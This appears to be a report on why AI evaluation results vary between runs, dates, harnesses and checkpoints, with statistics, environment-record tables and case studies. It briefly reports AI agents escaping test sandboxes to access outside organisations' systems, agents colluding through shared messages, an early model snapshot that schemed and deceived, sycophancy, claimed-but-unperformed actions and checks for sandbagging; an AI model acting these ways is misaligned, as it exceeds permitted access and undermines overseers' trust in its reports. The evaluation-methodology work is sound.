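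Setting a seed also does not fix the build, the system prompt or the hardware. In *Advanced usage*, a page of its developer documentation, OpenAI promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to users who keep the seed and all other settings the same. The service also returns a system_fingerprint, a code for the backend configuration that helps users notice some changes. OpenAI warns of a small chance that answers will differ even if the fingerprint also matches. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, calls some variation "not uncommon" in that situation and says that longer answers are generally less repeatable. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed option. In a thread on its forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI has marked the option as deprecated in one interface and left it out of a newer one.

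Even a seed that worked perfectly would reproduce only one of the many results the model could have given. Running the test with ten different seeds is more informative because it shows how widely the results vary.

### Variation in refusals and agent tasks

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. At temperature 0, between 4.9% and 12.0% of the requests, depending on the model, got more than one label across the five seeds. At temperature 1, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%.

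Part of this variation came from the judge, which ran at its default temperature. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer all five times to 154 of the requests, but the judge still labelled the answers inconsistently for nine of them. Using three labels also increased the measured variation. Across all temperatures and seeds, 24.9% of requests changed label on average, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial help as refusal. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, so a test made up mostly of weapons questions might vary less.

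In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) isolated the effect of batch size by running three small models at temperature 0 and changing how many requests the server handled together. Automated scoring found that 0.51% of safety labels changed, compared with 0.14% of labels on knowledge and reasoning questions. But a single reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate for safety labels was about 0.16%, which is less than one prompt in a test of 400.

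In a wider comparison of 15 models, the automated rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. In that comparison, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed from refusal to compliance. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel, so a refusal rate moves less than the number of changed labels suggests. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases, 22 changed label again with ordinary software and none did with batch-invariant software.

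Larsen's figures are much higher partly because a request counts as unstable if any of its five answers gets a different label, and because nobody checked the labels by hand. On this evidence, rounding differences are too small to explain a gap of several points in a refusal rate, at least for small models that give short answers, though ordinary sampling can explain more.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each of several agents ten times with identical settings. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even at temperature 0. A developer who ran an agent once before and once after an update could therefore see a three-point gain due entirely to chance.

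### The margin of error for a failure rate

If a model fails on a proportion p of n independent prompts, the standard error of that proportion is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing this figure and the number of questions beside every score. About 95% of the time, the measured rate will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. For 400 prompts and a failure rate of 5%,

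SE = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.0109

or 1.09 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 × 1.09 ≈ 2.1 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9% to 7.1%.

When two groups each run such a test on their own prompts, both results contain error. If the true rate is 5% in both tests, the standard error of the difference is √(1.09² + 1.09²) ≈ 1.54 points, and chance alone will produce a gap of more than about 3.0 points (1.96 × 1.54) in roughly one comparison out of 20. The error is larger when the second rate is higher, so the difference between measured rates of 5% and 8% is not quite statistically significant, while the difference between 5% and 8.5% just is. The difference between 5% and 9% in the example at the start would be significant with 400 requests in each test. But a system card may contain 40 results, and an outsider who repeats all of them should expect about two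 significant differences by chance even if nothing has changed.

A test that rarely gives false alarms can still miss a real change. With 400 prompts per group, the true failure rate would have to rise from 5% to a little over 10% to give an 80% chance of detecting the worse build. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts. Each group would need about 3,650 prompts for a one-point gap to stand out from chance variation at a failure rate near 5%.

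### Repeated attempts at the same prompts

Testers often run each prompt several times, but ten attempts at each of 400 prompts are not equivalent to 4,000 different prompts. Suppose the model always fails on 20 of the 400 and never on the others. Ten attempts at each give 200 failures in 4,000 answers, still 5%. Putting n = 4,000 into the formula would shrink the margin from 2.1 points to 0.7, even though the extra attempts added no information about how the model handles other harmful requests.

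Miller separates the two sources of error. With K attempts at each of n prompts, the variance of the average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

where x is a prompt's own long-run failure rate and σ² is the variance of repeated answers to one prompt. Repeats reduce only the second term. Closely related prompts cause the same problem as repeats. On a mathematics test that has each question in ten languages, Miller found that the standard error was 1.62 points after allowing for the overlap, but 0.86 if every translation counted as a new question. A safety test that wraps one harmful request in ten different jailbreaks probably needs a similar correction. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, makes these calculations from a table of individual answers.

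Setting the temperature to 0 would also reduce the variation between attempts, but Miller advises against it unless the tester wants to study the model at temperature 0. A prompt that produces dangerous help in 10% of answers at the normal temperature might never do so at temperature 0, so the test would miss a failure that users can trigger by asking again.

Repeated runs are much more useful for checking whether a system has changed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the choice of questions adds no error if the tester cares only about one fixed set. This applies to an outsider who reruns the developer's own 400 prompts, so the three-point threshold is the most they would need to allow for sampling error. Suppose the model fails half the time on 40 of the prompts and never on the rest, which again averages 5%. Two single runs would have to differ by about 2.2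 points to suggest a change, but two averages of ten runs would have to differ by only 0.7. If the model always failed on the same 20 prompts and never on the others, even one changed result would suggest that something was different.

The outsider needs the results of repeated runs on each prompt to know which of these cases applies. If the developer has published only the rate and the number of prompts, the outsider has to use the three-point threshold instead.

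## What changes in the test environment between dates?

A difference in scores too large to be chance doesn't prove that the model build has changed. Two runs of a test may be months apart, and the tasks, software and machines may all have changed in that time. Most agent tests run in containers, which are packaged copies of an operating system and its programs that run separately from the rest of the machine. A container rebuilt in September can differ from the one that ran in March even if nobody has edited its build instructions.

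The table lists what can change while the weights stay the same, and what a tester would have to save to notice.

| What can change | How the score can move | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Task files | Maintainers correct a wrong answer key, and right answers start to count | Version and hash of the task set, list of changes |
| Package versions | An install script fetches a newer library, and code that used to run fails | Exact versions, or a hash of the whole container |
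| Computing resources | A run needs more memory than the limit allows and crashes | Guaranteed amount, hard limit, number of crashes |
| Time limits | A slow service leaves the agent fewer steps before time runs out | Limit, time per step, number of runs that reached the limit |
| Network access | The agent can look up answers, or cannot install what it needs | Connection test from inside the container, traffic log |
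| Live websites | Pages change, disappear or begin to include the answer | Dated copy of every page the agent opened |
| Target software | An update removes the flaw that the agent is supposed to exploit | Version and hash of the program, a known solution that worked that day |
| Harness | The agent gains or loses tools, memory or attempts | Code version, settings, full transcripts |
| Model used as a grader | A newer judge is stricter or more lenient | Dated identifier, judging prompt, saved verdicts |

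### Computing resources and time limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how memory and processing power affect evaluation results. While running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, Anthropic noticed that its scores did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated that amount as both the minimum and the maximum, so it stopped any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The company that hosts the leaderboard's containers lets them exceed it briefly.

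Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Container errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount reduced crashes but changed the score no more than chance could explain, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. From there to no limit, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python libraries, which works with generous memory but crashes under a tight limit before the agent has written any of its solution,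 while others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

The effect depends on the test. On SWE-bench, whose programming tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks state both a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit for each task, and it distrusts leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the set-ups match.

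These figures all come from capability tests, which count a crashed run as a failure. A safety test that counts harmful actions may well score a crashed run as harmless, so extra memory could make the same model look more dangerous by preventing crashes. If an agent does harm in 10% of the runs it completes and 5.8% of runs crash, the measured harm rate is 9.4%. Anthropic did not test this, but the possibility is a good reason to report crashes separately.

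Time limits can have a similar effect. An agent with a 60-minute limit gets 120 steps if the service takes 30 seconds per step, but only 80 if it takes 45. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because its service slows down when busy, though it did not measure this. A developer can reserve machines for its tests, but outside testers usually can't. Anthropic suggests running tests on several days to average out the variation.

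### Corrected tasks and answer keys

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in the version released on 12 June, or 42% of the original 350. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), also from Epoch AI, reports that models kept a similar ranking but all scored higher.

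In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If all 19 errors had caused the grader to reject correct answers, a model that solved every problem as intended would have scored 62% in May and 100% in June. Some of the errors may not have had that effect, but a Tier 4 score is hard to interpret without a version number. Epoch has kept the first version available, so readers can find out which version a score refers to.

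Epoch AI also publishes the test conditions. The prompt gives exact versions of eight Python libraries and a limit of 1,000,000 tokens, and it requires the model to submit an answer once it has used 660,000. Each piece of code may run for up to 30 seconds on "typical commodity hardware for the year 2025". The hardware condition is the least exact, since a calculation that takes 35 seconds on one ordinary machine may take 25 on another.

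OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, so scores on that benchmark may also change when somebody repairs them. Testers sometimes leave out tasks because they cannot get the containers to work. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A score of 70% on those 477 would be 66.8% if the missing 23 counted as failures.

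### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

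| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's summary gives the best score on each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these come from different effort settings. At high effort, scores on the two harnesses differed by 45 points. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort, and the run cost slightly less.

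Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI can reasonably argue that the second is closer to what its customers use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol from retaining the reasoning and compressing the conversation. Scores can mislead when they are reported without naming the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for Sol, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's own launch coverage had made the same comparison.

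The choice of harness matters in safety tests of dangerous capabilities because an agent that loses its reasoning between steps may fail at a long harmful task that it could complete with a better harness. A low score on a minimal harness is therefore weak evidence about what a determined user could get from the same weights.

### METR's re-measurement of Claude Opus 4.5

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR raised its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 320 after changing its testing software and its task suite at the same time (METR, 2026). It replaced Vivaria, its own software for running tests, with Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI. It also expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it updated another 53, often because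 an instruction was confusing or a scoring function had errors.

METR also ran the old tasks on the new software, so readers can separate the effects of the two changes. Switching to Inspect lowered the estimate on the old tasks from 289 minutes to 270, and the new suite then raised it to 320. A reader with only the first and last figures would see an 11% rise and miss that the two changes had opposite effects.

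Both steps could still be due to chance. The 95% interval was 106 to 1,258 minutes for the estimate of 270, and 170 to 729 for the estimate of 320. METR also compared results task by task, which is more sensitive, and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria than on Inspect. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. On the new suite it was 116 and 119, so the harness effect also depended on the tasks.

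METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. It ran the new tasks on the old software for two others before the developer withdrew them.

About a month later, the estimates changed again without any new runs. METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The values of h and β should be the ones that fit the observed results best. METR's code had also been subtracting a penalty for large values of β, which made the curves too shallow. In March 2026, METR (2026) explained that removing the penalty had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The choice of tasks can matter even more. Leaving out the few tasks that METR has made public lowers the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours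 11 minutes.

METR publishes its analysis code and data, so others can recalculate the old estimates. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page has a dated log that lists the March correction. According to the same page, METR often has to restart runs because the software breaks or a task needs fixing. An environment can therefore change during an evaluation, and a single date would not capture that.

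### Reproducing gpt-oss-20b's scores

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, so anyone can run the exact build it released. At high reasoning effort, the model solved 60.7% of SWE-bench Verified, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At medium effort, it scored 90.4% with tools and 72.1% without them on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Mavrin's *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) found that nobody had independently reproduced the scores with tools, because OpenAI had disclosed neither the tools nor the harness. OpenAI reported a score of 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified for the larger gpt-oss-120b, but that model scored 26% on the public leaderboard.

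Mavrin saw in the leaderboard logs that the model had called a file-editing tool named apply_patch 860 times, although the leaderboard's harness had no such tool. He suspected that the model had learned to use it in training. To find other tools of this kind, he gave gpt-oss-20b 651 pieces of reasoning from agent logs, defined no tools, and recorded which tools it tried to call. He also asked the model to list its tools. It named more than 170, most of them invented, so he counted a tool as real only if the model also tried to call it when no tools were defined. That left a handful of tools for running commands, listing folders, searching, and opening and editing files.

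The message format was a second obstacle. OpenAI had trained the model on a format called Harmony. Existing software converts Harmony to a more common format, which may distort the output, so Mavrin wrote a harness that uses Harmony directly. He also had to move the tool definitions from where OpenAI's guide recommends to the system message, because otherwise the model did not call the tools reliably.

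| Test | OpenAI's score | Mavrin's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high effort | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2–64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3–57.7% |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium effort | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5–95.0% |

This is about as good as a reproduction gets, but it has weaknesses. Mavrin knew the target scores while he was building the harness. At high effort, he restarted runs that had exceeded the model's maximum input length until they produced a final answer. This may have raised the score, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether OpenAI did the same. He changed the tools and the format together and does not report how much each contributed. He also attributes the 36-point gap on gpt-oss-120b to the harness, which is plausible, but he tested only the smaller model.

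The public weights made the search possible. The model could not have changed, so Mavrin could treat every discrepancy as a fault in his own set-up. With a hosted model, he would also have had to suspect that the build had changed.

### Changing graders

Newer judge models can give very different verdicts. In *MUSE*, GPT-5.2 labelled less than half as many answers harmful as GPT-4o did. The provider of a hosted judge may also change the build without changing its name, as with the model being graded, or retire the judge altogether. Testers can prepare for this by saving every answer and verdict. They can also keep a few hundred answers that people have labelled and have each new judge score those first. If the new judge flags 12% of that set as harmful and people flagged 8%, a four-point rise in the next test may come from the judge.

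Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of an agent's run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. A later grader can check the booking only if the tester has saved the database as well as the agent's answers.

Graders written as ordinary code can differ too. ExploitGym is a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. The published grader requires both the right string and evidence that the agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's internal version of the grader did not check the second condition. On the same transcripts, the internal version's score would be equal to or higher than the published grader's.

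### Live websites and frozen document collections

Internet access can change what a test measures. Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, examined runs of SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from real software projects. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 Max solved, it had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the projects' later history, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor made both changes together, so it is unknown how much of each drop came from restricting internet access. Solutions tend to spread online after a test comes out, so an agent with open access could score higher each year on the same build.

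Tests that require an agent to use the web can't turn off web access, so they usually use a frozen document collection. The tester saves a large set of pages on one date and gives the agent a search tool that covers only those pages. Every later run then finds the same documents if the tester also keeps the same search software, since a new ranking method would return different pages. If the tester saves the pages before publishing the questions, the answers cannot leak into the collection.

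A frozen collection of pages is less realistic than the live web. The agent can read pages but cannot log in, fill in a form or buy anything unless the tester builds working copies of the sites. It may fail a task only because nobody saved a page it looked for. A capable model might also infer that it is in a test because no page is newer than a certain date.

How much a frozen collection of web pages limits a test depends on the claim. A tester who wants to know whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page can write that page and add it to the collection, and loses little by not using the live web. But testing whether an agent can gather enough material online to make a dangerous substance requires the live web, because what is available there is part of the risk. A low score on pages saved in 2025 would not be reassuring if better sources appeared in 2026. A tester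 who can run both kinds of test could use the frozen collection to compare results from different dates and the live web to estimate the current risk, saving a copy of each live page the agent opens.

### Environments in an unexpected state

A record of settings is useful only if the environment had those settings. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to the real systems of outside organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The faulty set-ups date from April to July, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). In a statement quoted by Capacity, Anthropic says its prompt told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access.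 Internet access was available because of a misunderstanding with the company's evaluation partner.

Anyone who filled in the record from the prompt would have written "no network" for all of these runs. Anthropic discovered the fault because it had kept the transcripts. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic went through more than 141,000 runs.

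OpenAI was wrong about several features of its own ExploitGym evaluation in July, during which its agents broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. It had meant the agents to work separately. Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the incident with METR, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The usual margin of error assumes independent runs. If runs share information in groups of m, and their results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score is larger by a factor of

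1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 900 runs in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the design effect is 3.7, so the runs give about as much precision as 243 independent ones.

Some of the tasks were also impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Some of those may be very hard, but if all were impossible, no honest score could exceed 78%. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, from the newsletter abstatisticalconsulting, puts the share of possible tasks lower, at 60–70%. Both figures could be right if the models reached some correct answers without using the intended flaw, since OpenAI's grader would have accepted those.

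Repeating this evaluation in a repaired environment would be difficult even for OpenAI. The main model involved was an internal research prototype, and OpenAI (2026) says it has deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

Testers can catch some of these faults by checking the environment from inside at the start and end of each evaluation. A short script can try to reach an outside address and look for files left by other runs. Testers can also run a known solution to each task to confirm that the task can be solved that day. The record should include the results next to the intended settings.

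### One test on two dates

Suppose a group tests an open-weight model so that it can rule out a changed build. An agent attempts 400 office tasks once each, and a judge model counts the tasks in which it does something harmful. The count is 20 (5%) on 3 March and 36 (9%) on 14 September, a gap too large to put down to chance. The group has kept this record:

| Field | 3 March | 14 September | Could it explain the change? |
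|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | 7c1e | 7c1e | No |
| Inference software and hardware | Version 5, one GPU type | The same | No |
| Harness version | 41d0 | 41d0 | No |
| Task set | Version 1.2 | Version 1.3, 12 tasks reworded | Yes, for those 12 |
| Hash of the container | b83a | b83a | No |
| Memory, guaranteed and limit | 2 GB, 2 GB | 2 GB, 6 GB | Yes |
| Crashed runs, scored as harmless | 24 | 2 | Yes |
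| Time limit, runs that reached it | 30 minutes, 3 | 30 minutes, 3 | Unlikely |
| Connection test from inside | No connection | No connection | No |
| Web pages | Saved on 1 February | The same collection | No |
| Judge model | Build of November 2025 | Build of June 2026 | Yes |
| Analysis code | e02f | e02f | No |

The group starts with the judge because it can rescore the saved March transcripts without running the agent again. The newer judge labels 28 of the March runs harmful instead of 20, which accounts for eight of the 16 additional cases. The group then looks at the 22 tasks that crashed in March but finished in September under the higher memory limit. Five of those ended in harm. Among the 12 reworded tasks, the newer judge labels one March run and three September runs harmful.

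On the remaining 366 tasks, the newer judge labels 27 runs harmful in March and 28 in September, or 7.4% and 7.7%. Five cases are few, so the group can check the effect of memory by rerunning the 22 tasks several times under each memory limit. If the group had used a hosted model and a gap of several percentage points had remained on the 366 unchanged tasks, it would have had good reason to suspect the build or the served system.

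## Do results from an earlier build hold for the released one?

Developers often know that the build they tested differs from the one they release, and argue that the results still apply. OpenAI made this argument for o1, describing the later training as incremental. The argument can work for tests of whether a model is capable of something dangerous, but it is much weaker for tests of how often a model refuses, lies or schemes.

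### The developers' case

A language model learns most of its factual knowledge in pre-training, when it predicts the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse some requests. If the last changes before a release only correct formatting, tone or needless refusals, they are unlikely to teach the model new virology.

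Testing also takes time. The Last Ones, a UK AISI cyber test that simulates an attack on a company network, has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the strongest models had ten attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

If every late change to the weights restarted tests this long, outside testers would probably lose the most, because they already get little time. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), UK AISI tested an early snapshot (checkpoint) over three working days. Apollo Research did not have enough time for a formal assessment, given how often the model remarked that it was being tested.

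A rule that only tests of the final weights count could make models less safe. Fixing a fault that testers found creates a new build, so the developer would have to choose between fixing it and being able to count the tests already completed.

Dangerous-capability tests need only an upper bound on the released model's score, because the developer wants to know whether the model could give serious help to, say, someone building a weapon. The developer can estimate that bound by testing several builds and taking the highest result. Anthropic ran these tests for Claude Opus 4.6 on partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot and a helpful-only build. It also manually reviewed cases where scores had dropped sharply between snapshots, in case the model had begun to underperform on purpose, and found no sign of that.

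Testing several builds can be more cautious than testing only the released one, because refusals can lower the released build's score.

### A ceiling with a margin

Suppose a developer runs one capability test on k builds and gets the scores S₁ to Sₖ. Let R be the score that a determined user could get from the released build, and m a safety margin. The argument then claims that

R ≤ max(S₁, …, Sₖ) + m

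If the earlier build's score plus a margin is below the threshold at which the developer would need stronger safeguards, the released build is below it too. The margin has to cover any gains from later training and from better tools or prompts, as well as the sampling error in the scores.

For example, the threshold might be 50%. A near-final checkpoint scores 41%, and a helpful-only build from the same point in training scores 44%. The developer adds a 5-point margin to the higher score, estimates that the release will score at most 49%, and concludes that it is below the threshold. Later training adds 4 points, and users find tools that add another 3.

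| Stage | Ordinary build | Without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Tested score | 41% | 44% |
| After later training | 45% | 48% |
| With better tools as well | 48% | 51% |

A user who accepts the model's refusals gets 48%, so the ceiling holds for that user. But if refusals caused the 3-point gap between the two tested builds, a user with a good jailbreak gets 51%, which is above both the ceiling and the threshold. The two gains then total 7 points, but the developer had allowed for only 5 and could not have detected the problem from either tested score.

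In the same example, a score of 44% on 400 questions has a 95% margin of error of nearly 5 points, so sampling error alone would use up the developer's whole allowance before any further training.

These details matter much less when a result is far from a threshold. To reach OpenAI's threshold on the protein-mutation test, a later build of GPT-6 Astra would have had to improve by half on the better of the two tested builds. A few corrections before launch seem very unlikely to have produced that large a gain.

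Better tools can improve a model's result by more than any ordinary margin allows for. One of Anthropic's tests for Claude Opus 4.6 asked the model to speed up code that runs on AI chips. Anthropic's threshold was a 300-fold speedup, which it equates with 40 hours of expert work. The model reached 427-fold with a new scaffold, more than double its result with Anthropic's standard set-up, which was therefore below 214-fold. A developer who had only the standard result and added a generous margin of 40% would have estimated a ceiling just under 300-fold and concluded that the model fell short of the threshold.

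Anthropic wrote that it was "unclear" how far the model was from the next risk level for autonomous research, and that it could not cleanly rule that level out. Most of its automated tests in this area had reached their limit. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom, by its count, believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted them and reports that each had either imagined a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

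Mowshowitz objects that the survey asked staff whether replacement was more likely than not, whereas ruling it out requires a much lower probability. He is right that an upper bound differs from a best guess. Once the highest score plus a reasonable margin exceeds the threshold, the inequality no longer shows that the model is below it, and an opinion survey is a poor substitute.

An earlier build's score can be a correct ceiling for the released build's score and still be a poor estimate of it. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on its first ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of visual puzzles, and measured 75.7% within its cost limit. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different build that used less computing power, and it scored 53% at medium effort, more than 20 points lower.

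### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. UK AISI reported that the model had completed The Last Ones, a simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of its 32 steps. The model had not completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. The institute did not name the checkpoint it tested.

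Anthropic later gave UK AISI a newer build of the model. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this build completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The institute concluded that later iterations of the same model can "meaningfully change" its estimates of what frontier models can do.

The completion counts are weak evidence for a difference between the two checkpoints. Given nine successes in total on The Last Ones, Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance. Nine successes can be distributed over 20 attempts in 167,960 ways, and in 62,120 of them one checkpoint gets at least six. That gives p ≈ 0.37, so two equally capable builds would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

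The same calculation for Cooling Tower gives p ≈ 0.21 if the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts. But both results are in the same direction, and testing the two networks together gives p ≈ 0.07. The institute would need about 42 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. At 100 million tokens per attempt, one test of one build would use up to 4.2 billion tokens.

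Other tests support the institute's conclusion better than its own counts do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared two versions of Mythos Preview. The "early" version, from an internal checkpoint, was very close to GPT-5.5 in these skills. The "April" version, which Anthropic gave to the Glasswing partners, was much stronger, about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The two versions were not run on all the same benchmarks, so part of the gap between them is an estimate.

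Epoch AI treats UK AISI's newer checkpoint as the April version, although UK AISI does not identify it that way. If Epoch AI is right, UK AISI's first published results described a weaker build than the one the partners were already using. In the public debate, some commentators relied on tests of the early version when they said Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which was roughly true of that version.

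In its first report, UK AISI cautiously concluded that the model was "at least" capable of attacking small, poorly defended networks, which remains true if a later build is stronger. It also warned that performance was still rising at the token limit, and that the model had failed Cooling Tower on the ordinary office systems before it reached the industrial ones. The scores would have misled only readers who took them as an upper limit. An upper limit based on the first checkpoint would have needed a margin of 30 points on each network to hold.

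### Refusals, honesty and scheming

The inequality depends on late training adding little to what a model can do. Refusals are different because late training often targets them directly. A developer may train a model to refuse more questions about weapons one week and fewer harmless medical questions the next. The released build may therefore give harmful answers much more or much less often than the tested build. Taking the worst rate among several checkpoints is still sensible, but the released build's rate could be worse because of the last round of training. Helpful-only builds are useful for measuring capability, but not refusals, because the developer has removed that behaviour.

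Claude Opus 4 improved between early testing and release. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot and found that it schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against releasing that snapshot. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it in May, and reported that it had largely fixed the underlying problem, the model's excessive willingness to follow harmful instructions. Developers can fairly cite this as a reason to test early builds, but Apollo's results did not describe the model that customers received, and the evidence of improvement came mainly from Anthropic's own tests. Late training can also make behaviour worse, as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did by making the model flatter users more.

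One round of training can improve one safety result and worsen another. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a 14% rate of cooperation with misuse in chat, down from 33% for Grok 4.1. In agent tasks where the system prompt encouraged misuse, the rate rose from 20% to 32%. xAI explains the rise as a side effect of teaching the model to follow system prompts more closely. Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 are separate releases, so the training between them was probably longer than between two checkpoints of one model. But a developer might also improve instruction-following shortly before a launch.

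xAI reports its own results on the final deployed checkpoint unless it states otherwise. The outside evaluators, however, tested refusals, deception and scheming on an early version. They were therefore using an early build to test the traits that carry over least reliably, and the card does not include their results.

It would make more sense to run long capability tests on early builds and repeat the refusal tests on the final one. xAI's refusal test is several thousand single requests, which a model can answer quickly and another model can grade, so the developers' argument about time is weak for refusal tests. It is stronger for scheming tests, since three days may well be too short for them.

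When several builds have been tested, publishing the highest score is the cautious choice for a dangerous capability but the least cautious choice for a desirable trait, such as refusing harmful requests.

In April 2025, Meta entered a conversation-tuned variant of Llama 4 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The variant ranked second, but the build Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when LMArena later added it. People respond to a model's style as well as its ability, so tuning can greatly change how much they like its answers without making the model more capable.

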